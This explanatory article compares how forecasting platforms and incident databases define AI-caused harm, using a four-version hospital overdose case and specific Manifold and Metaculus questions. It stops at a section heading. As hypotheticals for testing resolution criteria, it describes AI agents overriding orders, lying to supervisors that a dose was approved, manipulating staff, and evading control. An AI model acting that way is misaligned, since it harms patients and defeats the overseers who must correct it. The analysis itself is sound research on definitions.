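# What counts as an AI-caused incident: definitions in forecasting questions and incident databases

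## What a question about AI-caused harm has to settle

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system played a part in harm to people, property or the environment. People disagree about how large that part must be. The disagreement matters in practice to forecasters, who estimate the probability of AI disasters of a given size, and to editors of incident databases, who collect reports of past harms so that developers can learn from them. Both groups need a written rule that separates AI incidents from ordinary accidents, crimes and software faults, and they have written different ones.

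Most definitions in use fall into three types. Under the strict definition, harm counts only if it followed directly from the decisions, actions or output of a sufficiently advanced AI. Under the malfunction definition, it counts only if an AI system acted against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The broad definition includes any harm in which an AI system played a causal role, including harm that people caused on purpose and harm from simple single-purpose systems.

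An event can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so a forecast is hard to interpret without its definition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of a survey from May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A reader who takes "AI-driven" to mean a machine turning on its makers would misunderstand what the 62% refers to.

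### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question has a wording, usually one sentence with a date in it, and a set of resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the question ends as Yes, No or void. The resolver is the person or body that applies those rules to what happened.

People read a forecasting question's wording first, but its resolution criteria determine how it resolves. Metaculus, an online platform that pools forecasts from its users, describes these criteria as "akin to a legal contract". They are how forecasters agree on what they are predicting and how the platform will score them. If background text on the question page conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence. This is partly for fairness, because if two careful people interpret a question in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through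 no fault of their own. The pooled probability is also less useful, since it averages answers to two different questions.

In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI developer Anthropic. The institute explained that this restriction did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

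On Metaculus, nobody receives a score if a question is resolved as Ambiguous or annulled. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the question has failed, either because its criteria did not anticipate what happened or because an unstated assumption proved false. Questions about AI harm are vulnerable to both outcomes. Investigators may never establish whether a model's output led to a crash, or they may establish this fully but the criteria may not cover the event.

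Even well-run platforms annul questions fairly often. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%, and the share of its yes-or-no questions that resolve as Yes at about 30%. Both figures cover all topics. The annulment rate is probably higher for questions about causation, though the paper has no separate figure for them.

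The same paper contains some evidence that the void rate depends on the resolver as well as on the question. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, with three agents on each. The three agents disagreed on 131 questions and would have voided none on their own. A different model, used to break the ties, voided five. A human expert then carefully reviewed a random sample of 100 questions and judged that three should be void.

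### Markets, pools and panels

Platforms differ in where the probability comes from and in who gets to be the resolver.

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money, called mana. Traders buy shares that pay out one unit if an outcome happens, so a price of 0.50 implies a 50% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 0.10 on each share bought at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Anyone can write a question, and its author resolves it, using their own judgement where they see fit. Moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances. Under Manifold's guidance, they let an author's reading stand if it is defensible, "even if poorly". If nobody can tell what the criteria mean, moderators first try to get the author to decide. If that fails, three out of three moderators must agree on an interpretation; otherwise they cancel the market.

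Cancelling means resolving to "N/A", which returns everyone's mana. By April 2026 Manifold had reserved that option for moderators and staff, and it warned authors not to write questions that rely on it. Yet at least one question on AI harm, Eterevsky's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, specified N/A for certain in-between cases in a copy from July 2025. Authors can also resolve to a percentage. One user argues in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that when something only partly happened, it is usually better for the author to declare that the event "counts as 75% YES" and pay out accordingly. This works well enough for settling traders' balances, but it is less useful to someone who wanted to know whether AI had caused a disaster.

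Metaculus users enter probabilities directly rather than trading, and the platform publishes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. Only its administrators can resolve a question, except for a small number that Metaculus considers especially important. For those, it names a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority over the outcome.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It had 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, alongside 60 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy and 1,400 members of the public. They answer five or six questions in a roughly monthly survey. Experts get a flat fee of $2,000 for a full year and can also win prizes for accuracy. The institute mostly reports medians.

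Murphy and colleagues resolve some questions against outside data and others against their expert panel's own later answers. They asked, for example, whether the average panelist would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone writing a question about AI harm could likewise let a future panel decide whether AI caused it. Such a question would be easier to resolve, but forecasters would be predicting what experts will believe about the cause, which may differ from the actual cause.

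### What an incident database is for

An incident database is an archive of things that went wrong. Volunteers and paid editors maintain the AI Incident Database, a public collection modeled on civil aviation's records. Aviation authorities record both accidents, where people die or aircraft suffer substantial damage, and incidents, where the risk of an accident rises sharply. For example, a cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* partly credits this record-keeping for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

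The aim for AI is the same, to make similar failures less likely to recur. By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 press and other third-party reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Researchers can look for patterns across these cases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), for instance, takes the recent surge in incidents as a sign that current approaches to prevention may be falling short.

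Including doubtful cases does little harm to this purpose. The AI Incident Database's *About* page tells contributors to submit an event whenever they are unsure whether it qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm, without independently adjudicating every factual claim. If one in twenty entries is marginal, a researcher can filter those out and still learn from the rest.

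If the only large disaster before a forecasting question's deadline is a borderline case, the resolver's judgment of that one event determines the answer and every forecaster's score. Near misses are some of the most useful entries in a safety archive, but they don't count toward a question that requires a hundred deaths.

Incident databases and forecasting questions also differ in whether anyone can change the rules later. Computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on what counts as artificial intelligence, so the AI Incident Database uses "adaptive criteria", which its editors expand as new kinds of case arrive. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says in *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* that monitoring AI risks requires a definition that is "precise yet adaptable". The writer of a forecasting question can make it precise but can't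 really adapt it once people have committed to probabilities, because a change of meaning can damage scores that forecasters earned in good faith. Metaculus is therefore wary of clarifying a question that has been open for a long time.

### The decisions behind every definition

A definition of AI-caused harm has to specify which systems count as AI. Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, while a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training on data. These models range from narrow ones built for a single task, such as reading printed text, to general systems that hold conversations and operate computers. A definition could include every system that contains a learned model, or only those above some level of capability. If it uses the word "AI" without specifying this, the resolver has to decide which systems count.

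The question also has to specify how closely the AI system must be linked to the harm. Definitions range from requiring only that an AI system was somewhere in the chain of events to requiring that the harm followed directly from what the system did. Some authors add the counterfactual condition that the harm would not have happened without the AI, which requires deciding what to imagine in its place.

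People are nearly always part of the causal chain too. They design the system and choose to use it, and they may also act on its output, fail to check that output, or deliberately use the system to do harm. A definition has to specify which of these human contributions, if any, mean that the event doesn't count as AI-caused.

The remaining decision is how much harm is needed, and of what kind. The AI Incident Database has no minimum and accepts near harm. Eterevsky's question counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage meets its threshold. The expert panel set its threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion, which would value a life at $2 billion if the figures were read as an exchange rate. A definition must also specify what counts as damage. The AI Incident Database's page lists a trading algorithm that sets off a "flash crash" as an example incident, whereas the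 Manifold question explicitly excludes such temporary market crashes.

### One death, four versions

A hypothetical case helps separate these decisions. A hospital patient who should receive 1 mg of a drug receives 10 mg and dies that night. The body, the blood level of the drug and the death certificate are the same in every version below.

- In the code version, the software in an infusion pump works out how much liquid to deliver. A programmer got a unit conversion wrong, so the program treats a strength stated per decilitre as if it were per litre. The pump delivers ten times the correct volume. The program contains no learned model.
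- In the OCR version, a doctor writes "1.0 mg" on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR), a narrow model that turns images of writing into text, misses the decimal point and enters "10 mg" in the pharmacy system. A pharmacist prepares what the screen shows, and a nurse gives it.
- In the advice version, a nurse asks a language model, a general system trained on large amounts of text, what dose the patient should have. It recommends 10 mg. The nurse could look the figure up, does not, and gives the injection.
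- In the agent version, the hospital has connected an AI agent, a language model that can operate software by itself, to its ordering system. The doctor's order of 1 mg is correct. The agent changes it to 10 mg, and an automated pump carries out the new order before anyone looks at it.

A rule about which systems count as AI could divide these four versions in more than one way, even though what happens to the patient is the same in each. If any learned model qualifies, only the code version is excluded. If only advanced models qualify, the OCR version is excluded too.

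A rule about human involvement sorts the four versions differently. If the harm must reach the patient with nobody in between who could have stopped it, the code and agent versions both qualify, although they involve the least and the most sophisticated technology of the four. The OCR and advice versions both have a nurse at the bedside, but only the nurse in the advice version asked for a judgement and chose to rely on it. The nurse in the OCR version gave what the pharmacist had prepared and had no particular reason to think a machine had been involved.

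The causal link is harder to establish. The OCR model miscopied a handwritten number, as a tired clerk might have done, but made no decision about dosing. The language model did produce a dose, but its answer could harm nobody until the nurse acted on it. Whether "directly caused" covers either model depends on what "directly" means in the criteria, and two sensible resolvers could disagree about that.

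Other small changes to the story also change how the harm is classified. If the nurse in the advice version wants the patient dead and asks the model for a lethal dose, the same injection becomes misuse, which is harm that a person causes on purpose using an AI system. If the agent changed the order because a hospital manager carelessly told it to round all doses up to the nearest 10 mg, it is no longer obvious that the agent acted against anybody's instructions.

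One death is too few for any of the large forecasting questions, so suppose that a supplier installed the same faulty system in a hundred hospitals and one patient died in each. In all four versions, the combined deaths now reach a threshold of 100. The criteria would still have to specify whether deaths from one fault, spread over a hundred hospitals and perhaps several months, count as one event or a hundred.

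## Only harm that an advanced AI directly caused

Oleg Eterevsky's question on Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, defines an AI incident strictly and in detail. Eterevsky wrote it because people are starting to use AI in higher-stakes settings, where a mistake could do serious damage. He rules on each year up to 2030 separately. A copy from October 2025 contains the criteria and his replies to traders, which clarify several points.

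### The criteria

An incident counts only if it was "a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output" and would not have happened without the AI. The system at fault must be "a sufficiently advanced AI model". Eterevsky rules out traditional software bugs and simple narrow models, such as OCR or speech recognition. All the damage must come from a single event.

In the hospital example, these criteria exclude the code and OCR versions, and the agent version fits them well. The advice version is harder to classify because the nurse also played a part.

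Eterevsky's examples on Manifold give a better idea of what he means by "direct". He lists five incidents that would qualify if they did enough damage:

- An aircraft crashes while an AI is piloting it.
- A chatbot convinces 100 people to kill themselves.
- AI-led military hardware carries out a strike that its operators did not intend, and that would not have happened under manual control.
- A building designed by an AI collapses.
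- An AI-led cyberattack, impossible without the AI, causes a major leak or takes down a widely used service such as Gmail.

A case can evidently count even if the harm also depends on what people do. Each of the chatbot's victims makes a decision, and a construction crew puts up the building. Someone may even have wanted the harm, since Eterevsky requires the military strike to be unintended but doesn't require this of the cyberattack. In all five cases, the AI made the judgement that mattered, such as where to strike or how to hold up a roof. On that reading, the advice version probably qualifies too, because the model chose the dose.

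The single-event clause is unclear. Eterevsky says that cumulative damage from multiple incidents doesn't count, which seems to exclude a hundred hospitals that each lose one patient. But he counts a chatbot that talks 100 people into suicide, even though it would probably do so in separate conversations over weeks or months. He may be treating one system's repeated behaviour as one event. If so, a fault shared by a fleet of self-driving cars might also qualify, and so might the hundred hospitals.

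Other authors have explicitly made the opposite choice. A trader on Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* asked whether occasional deaths caused by a large fleet of self-driving cars would count once they added up to 1,000, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The question's author said they would.

### Adding up the damage

Eterevsky adds $10 million for each death to the financial losses and compares the total with his $1 billion threshold. An accident that kills 60 people and causes $400 million in losses just reaches the threshold, because the deaths add $600 million. A cyberattack that kills nobody would have to cause $1 billion in losses. Eterevsky assigns no dollar value to injuries, so they presumably count only through costs such as medical treatment.

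Eterevsky generally excludes stock-market losses, whether or not they come from a temporary crash. For example, a fall in a company's share price after its AI says something embarrassing doesn't count. Without this exclusion, a product launch could count as a disaster. A commenter on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of forecasting questions on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the sudden popularity of the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved technology stocks by something like $1 trillion. That is a thousand times Eterevsky's threshold, although there was no accident.

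SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, uses similar numbers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that such a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill also excludes losses in share value. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the same 50-death and $1 billion thresholds for the statute.

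The two schemes can still give different results for the same accident. Suppose one kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property. It meets neither of California's thresholds, which apply separately, but Eterevsky would add the two kinds of harm together and get $1.3 billion.

### When somebody wanted the harm

The strict definition covers some misuse. A trader on Manifold asked Eterevsky whether a disaster would count if a person had told an AI to cause it. He answered in February 2025 that it depends on who does the planning. The disaster counts if the person gives the instruction without specifying any details, but not if the AI is more like a research assistant and has no overall control.

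He treats deepfakes and AI-generated libel in much the same way. They don't count when people use the AI as a tool, as they might use Photoshop, but a campaign that people start and an AI largely runs would count. He says that cases in between are a grey area and that he would void them.

In an earlier reply, Eterevsky used a different test. He imagined terrorists who ask ChatGPT for help with a bomb. He would resolve No if they build an ordinary bomb that they could have made from a manual, but Yes if ChatGPT invents a new type of bomb that makes a much bigger explosion. California's law has a similar exception for information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

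These two tests can conflict. Suppose the terrorists choose the target, date and method of attack, and ChatGPT contributes only the new explosive. The February 2025 reply points to No because the AI has no control over the plan, but the bomb reply points to Yes because the AI made the explosion much worse. The two replies therefore don't settle how Eterevsky would resolve the case.

### Carlini's "primary cause"

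Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, wrote a question that leaves the amount of damage open. It was one of about 30 questions he invited readers to answer in November 2024 in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Half asked for a probability, and the other half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure contained the true answer. He used "AI system" to mean a system that works without human input, including current language models with or without tools such as internet access.

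One question on Carlini's website is how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars in damage, an AI system will cause within three days. The Manifold market *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses the same text, which its author copied from the website. The AI has to be the "primary cause", which Carlini suggests thinking of as who is "legally (or morally) at fault".

Carlini counts harm over a period of time, so separate accidents add up. If self-driving cars become common, the total would include every death for which they are at fault within the three days. At 200 such deaths a day worldwide, it would reach 600, even if no single crash came near Eterevsky's threshold. Carlini also puts a thousand deaths level with $1 billion. If read as an exchange rate, this values a death at $1 million, a tenth of Eterevsky's figure, but Carlini doesn't say how to combine deaths with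 financial losses.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) looked at people's answers in February 2025. It was too early to grade them, so he examined how confident people had been. If people judge their 90% ranges well, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the truth. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, at most half of the ranges could contain the truth, whatever the result turned out to be. People were free to answer 0 to 100%, but they gave narrow ranges that didn't overlap enough.

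Carlini reports that this overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, presumably including the one about deaths and damage. On that question, overconfidence means that readers' ranges were too narrow, but we can't tell from this whether they expected too much harm or too little. Some readers may also have agreed about AI but disagreed about what "primary cause" includes.

### Human review as the dividing line

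Carlini illustrates "primary cause" with a bridge. If an AI designs the bridge, nobody reviews the design and the bridge collapses, the damage counts. But if a human engineer works with an AI that is known to make mistakes, reviews the design and signs it off, Carlini says in the text on Manifold that any failure is the human's fault. The two cases would be classified differently even though the drawings and the number of deaths could be identical.

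Eterevsky doesn't say whether anyone has checked the AI-designed building in his list, but he made a similar distinction for computer code. A trader suggested that the event might already have happened if ChatGPT or something like it had written the bug behind the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but offered no evidence that it had. In that outage, a faulty update from the security company crashed computers around the world. Eterevsky replied that if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, he would hesitate to attribute the problem fully to AI. He added that plenty of programmers use smart autocomplete and nobody blames AI for their bugs. The exchange dates from around August 2024, based on an April 2025 copy on Manifold.

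The idea behind both rulings is reasonable. If a reviewer understood a design and could have rejected it, then the reviewer decided to go ahead, and the AI supplied a draft, as a junior colleague might have.

Carlini's example and his general test give different answers if the engineer signs without opening the file. The example requires someone who "reviews and signs off", and this engineer has only signed, so the collapse seems to count. But the general test is who is at fault, and most people would blame an engineer who approved a bridge without looking at it, so by that test the collapse doesn't count.

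The engineering profession would hold the engineer responsible. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, concerns an engineer who used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review, adjusted a few elements and sealed them. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board concluded that sealing the plans without proper control over them was unethical, though using the tool was not unethical in itself. In its view, AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

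Licensing rules can go further and make the signature decisive. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* say that a licensed engineer keeps complete responsibility for the work "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". If Carlini's resolver followed that rule, a collapse could never count once a licensed engineer had sealed the plans, even if an AI had done all of the design and the engineer hadn't checked it. The answer would then depend on who is allowed to sign drawings in a given state, which has little to do with how dangerous the AI is.

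Eterevsky handles negligence differently. A trader on Manifold asked about a case where people failed to make the regular checks on an AI that their contract required. Eterevsky called this "a clear YES" because the harm would come from the unintended actions of a sufficiently general AI. An engineer who signs without reading hasn't checked either, so to be consistent, Eterevsky should count that collapse as well. The same reasoning applies to the nurse in the advice version, who could have looked up the dose and didn't. But under Carlini's fault test, the nurse might well be the primary cause.

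The two authors agree about cases with a careful reviewer and may disagree when the reviewer is careless. A resolver would also need to know how careful the reviewer was, which a signature doesn't show. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at least acknowledges this difficulty. One category it lists is a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Approving something without reading it is hardly meaningful oversight, but someone still has to decide how much attention would be enough.

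The human-review rule has a more serious problem when a careful reviewer misses the error. Suppose the engineer spends a week on the bridge design, but the flaw is too subtle for any engineer to notice. Carlini assigns the collapse to the human, and Eterevsky's reply about code suggests that he would hesitate to blame the AI. Yet the engineer had no realistic chance of preventing it. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tries to avoid this situation by requiring licensees to be able to reproduce an AI's output independently. As AI systems take on work that their reviewers could not do themselves, fewer reviews will meet that standard, and a sign-off will be weaker evidence of who made the decision.

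Under the EU's AI Act, an incident can count even if a human decision came between the AI's output and the harm. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including those that a system causes indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example of indirect causation in which an AI analyses a medical image incorrectly and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis, which then harms the patient. The draft excludes incidents that result from users' own unexpected errors. The difference from Carlini makes sense because the Commission wants the reports to give early warning of harmful patterns, and a system regularly misleading doctors is such a pattern, whoever is to blame for the final diagnosis.

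### The danger of handing over decisions

The best argument for the strict definition is that it measures how much damage an AI failure could do, which people need to know before they let an AI make important decisions on its own. Carlini gives this as his motivation in the text on Manifold. He writes that people do not generally put current AI systems in control of situations where they could cause catastrophic damage, but that this may change. He also mentions the worry that a misaligned AI might cause mass destruction intentionally.

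A hospital faces the same choice on a smaller scale when it decides whether an agent may change drug orders before a doctor sees them. Its managers would want to know what happens to patients when an AI's decision takes effect without a doctor's review. They would learn little from a statistic that mixed such cases with faulty pumps, misread handwriting and doctors who had used a chatbot to tidy up their notes.

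The definition also remains informative as AI becomes more common. Eterevsky's remark about autocomplete applies beyond programming. If engineers, pilots and doctors all use AI for some of their work, most large accidents will have some AI in their history, and a count of all accidents involving AI would eventually approach a count of all accidents. Counting only cases where the AI's own judgement caused the damage avoids this.

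The number of qualifying incidents depends on both how many decisions people hand over to AI and how risky each one is. A year without any might mean that AI pilots are safe, or that no airline has used them. The result is useful for estimating total harm, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular system would also need to know how often people already rely on systems like it.

The human-review rule is also likely to miss cases where people hand over decisions gradually. An organisation could keep a reviewer but give that person ten times as many designs to approve. The AI would then make most of the decisions in practice, but Carlini's rule would still attribute the failures to the reviewer because a human formally decides. Eterevsky's version is better at catching this because he is willing to count neglected checks, provided that the resolver can find out what the reviewer did.

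### How much depends on the author

Eterevsky leaves "direct" and "sufficiently advanced" undefined, so traders have to predict his judgement as well as how AI will develop. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* briefly makes the same criticism, noting that the question's creator judges whether a system is advanced enough and calling the somewhat subjective nature of Manifold questions "a bit problematic".

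His replies on Manifold rule out some readings but leave some ambiguity. The criteria require an "advanced" model, whereas his answer about neglected checks refers to a "sufficiently general" one. An AI that can only fly aircraft could be very advanced without being general, and an aircraft crash is the first example on his list. He probably didn't intend the change of word to matter, but it could affect whether an autopilot failure counts.

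Eterevsky seems aware of how much the resolution depends on his judgement. He has promised not to bet on the question, which removes one motive for a biased ruling, and he invites suggestions for a clearer rule on deepfakes. When a trader proposed resolving in-between cases to a percentage, Eterevsky said he would try to reach a definite Yes or No and might consider a flat 50% otherwise. He found a finer percentage for the degree of AI involvement "a bit too subjective". But a Yes or No requires the same judgement about the AI's involvement and affects traders' payouts more.

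By appealing to fault, Carlini leaves some of this judgement to courts and to ordinary moral opinion. The two can disagree, since a court can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even when nobody behaved badly. Courts also assign liability to people and companies, not to AI systems, so if "fault" meant legal fault, the total would always be zero. Carlini's self-driving example shows that he means something looser, roughly that the car drove badly and no human driver did. A resolver would have to work out how that standard applies to a bridge, a drug order or a cyberattack.

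## Only harm from AI acting against human intentions

Eterevsky would count a disaster that someone asked an AI to cause, as long as the AI did the planning. The malfunction definition excludes it because the AI did what somebody wanted.

Two Metaculus questions use this definition. The first, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars. The second has the same wording, with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. According to the LessWrong comparison of disaster questions, the criteria require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude disasters that a person ordered the AI to cause or that resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI properly.

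The idea behind the smaller question appears in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a LessWrong post by the person drafting the question. The author wanted examples of near-term harm "consistent with or supportive of alignment being a big deal", where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The draft question asked about an event "precipitated by AI", which could have included a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot. The published version says "AI malfunction" instead.

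In the hospital example, the agent version fits this definition well because the doctor ordered 1 mg and the agent changed it. The OCR version could also fit if the resolver accepts OCR as AI, since nobody wanted the misreading and the nurse wasn't careless. Eterevsky's criteria exclude the OCR version but probably include the advice version, which the Metaculus criteria might exclude because the nurse neglected to look up the dose. So the malfunction definition isn't simply a narrower version of the strict one.

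### Whose intentions count

An AI system usually has a developer, an operator who puts it to work, and users who give it instructions. These people can want different things. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate several kinds of risk partly by who has bad intent:

- In misuse, the user tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's wishes.
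- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend.
- In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut.

Misuse also goes against the developer's intentions, so a definition that mentions only those intentions would count cases where a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack. To exclude these cases, the definition must also mention the user's intentions.

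"Malfunction" seems to cover both misalignment and mistakes. The International AI Safety Report uses the word in a similarly broad way, grouping reliability problems with loss of control and putting malicious use in a separate category, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. This broad meaning makes the resolver's job easier, because they don't have to work out whether the hospital's agent "knew" that 10 mg was dangerous. But it also means that a disaster, such as one caused by an overloaded power line, could count even if we learn little from it about alignment.

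Attacks on AI systems are harder to classify. Hoffmann describes experiments in which flaws in Tesla's autopilot could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. If an attacker exploited such a flaw on a real road, the car would act against the intentions of its manufacturer and driver but as the attacker intended. Most people would call this a crime, but the attacker would not necessarily have given the system an order, so a definition that excludes harm an AI was ordered to cause may not exclude this case.

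### Other versions of the definition

Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series with thresholds from 100 to 1 billion deaths. The AI must be the main cause, and it must have done something that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. A disaster doesn't count if the AI was correctly following the orders of someone authorised to give them. Deaths from the same glitch over several months are counted together, so a fault shared by a hundred hospitals could reach the 100-death threshold.

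This exclusion depends on authority more than on intention. Suppose a terrorist steals an AI system and orders it to kill people. The terrorist had no right to give the order, so the AI's obedience might count as terrible judgement under the series, whereas the Metaculus pair would exclude the attack. The case is less clear if a general gives an illegal order to a military AI, because the general is authorised to command the weapon but perhaps not to use it in that way.

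Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has a stricter rule on human responsibility. The AI's actions must be unexpected and "not reasonably predictable by its operators". Incidents don't count if the operators knew about the risk and ignored it, or if people made the decisions and used AI as a tool, as in war.

Read literally, the word "predictable" could exclude the main scenario that the question is about, which the author presumably didn't intend. The question's background section mentions warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. If such a catastrophe happened, someone could argue that the operators should have predicted it because they had been warned for years.

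Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* asks about damage of more than $100 million in 2026. By the definition in a May 2026 copy of the question, an AI loses control if it operates in ways its developers didn't intend, evades human oversight or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". The question excludes human misuse and harm from a system operating as designed.

This description, which is labeled on the page as AI-generated, isn't entirely consistent. Developers don't intend their models to make up facts, so a costly made-up answer seems to meet the criteria. Yet the notes below the criteria list such "hallucinations" among the incidents that fall short of true loss of control. One trader seems to have had something much more dramatic in mind, and found it hard to imagine a $100 million incident in which the AI couldn't also install itself permanently on unsecured servers.

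Formal definitions of loss of control differ in the same way. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is stricter. It requires that AI systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that wipes a bank's records before an engineer switches it off wouldn't count under this definition, but it could do $100 million of damage.

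Christopher Potts used a shorter version at a workshop in April 2025 (*Propel AI hands-on session*). Small groups estimated the chance that, before 2030, an autonomous AI would cause harm costing over $1 billion through actions that were "not the result of deliberate guidance by humans". The groups could also revise the claim.

Potts gave the groups four pieces of evidence, and not all of them fit his condition. In 2008, Google News put the current date on an old story about a United Airlines bankruptcy, and the airline's shares briefly plunged. Nobody had guided the algorithm to do that. But he also listed a fake recording of a Slovak election candidate and a hoax about an explosion at the Pentagon, both from 2023, which people presumably made on purpose. These two examples show that AI-generated content can have large effects, but they are weak evidence about AI acting without human guidance.

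### Orders, neglect and deception

The versions differ most clearly in how they account for the people involved. Suppose again that the hospital's agent gives a patient a fatal dose. Someone might have told it exactly which order to change, or told it to kill the patient and left the method to it. Perhaps nobody wanted the death, but the staff who should have checked the agent's changes didn't. Or perhaps they did check, and the agent falsely told them the doctor had approved the new dose.

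The table shows whether each version would probably count the harm, assuming it was large enough and met the other criteria. It includes Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which is about an agent that company insiders switched on without meaning to harm the company.

| Version | Person gave detailed orders | Person gave only the goal | People failed to supervise | AI deceived people |
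|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus malfunction pair | No | No | No | Yes |
| Manifold disaster series | Possibly, if the person had no authority | Possibly, if the person had no authority | Depends on how serious the failure was | Yes |
| Manifold rogue-AI question | No | Probably not | Only if operators couldn't reasonably have predicted the harm | Yes, with the same condition |
| Manifold loss-of-control question | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
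| Potts | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold company-agent question | No | No | Yes, unless a person approved the harmful action | Only if the agent took the harmful action itself |
| Eterevsky's question on Manifold | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Unlike most of the others, Eterevsky counts cases where a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it. This suits his purpose, since an AI that plans an attack from a one-line request has made nearly all the important decisions. But such an AI may be perfectly obedient, so someone who wants to know whether AI systems do what people tell them should leave these cases out. Potts's wording is ambiguous here, because "deliberate guidance" could mean the original request or the detailed planning.

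The company-agent question excludes harm that a person does at an agent's suggestion, as well as buggy code that a person approves. Surprisingly, this means that if an agent lied to an employee and the employee then deleted the database, the damage wouldn't count. An AI that was good at manipulating people could therefore do enormous damage without the question resolving Yes, although this is one of the main things that people worried about misalignment fear.

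### Separating accidents from crime and war

The main reason to exclude harm that a person ordered the AI to cause is that misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Shah and colleagues propose to reduce misuse by restricting who can use dangerous capabilities, monitoring users and protecting models from theft. For misalignment, they propose better training and oversight, plus security measures that treat the AI itself as a possible threat. If a forecast combines the two, a developer can't tell from it which problem to work on.

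A broad count would also depend heavily on human conflict. Hoffmann notes that some military AI is designed to cause harm, so it can do so without malfunction or misuse. If two countries with AI-guided weapons went to war, AI-related deaths could rise sharply even if every weapon hit its intended target. That rise wouldn't be evidence that AI systems had become harder to control.

Malfunctions provide more direct evidence about control. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, harm from misalignment can happen even when everyone involved means well. Excluding negligence makes the evidence stronger. If an AI kills 100 people although its operators meant well and took sensible precautions, other careful operators have more reason to worry than if those operators had switched off their alarms.

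### Proving what people intended

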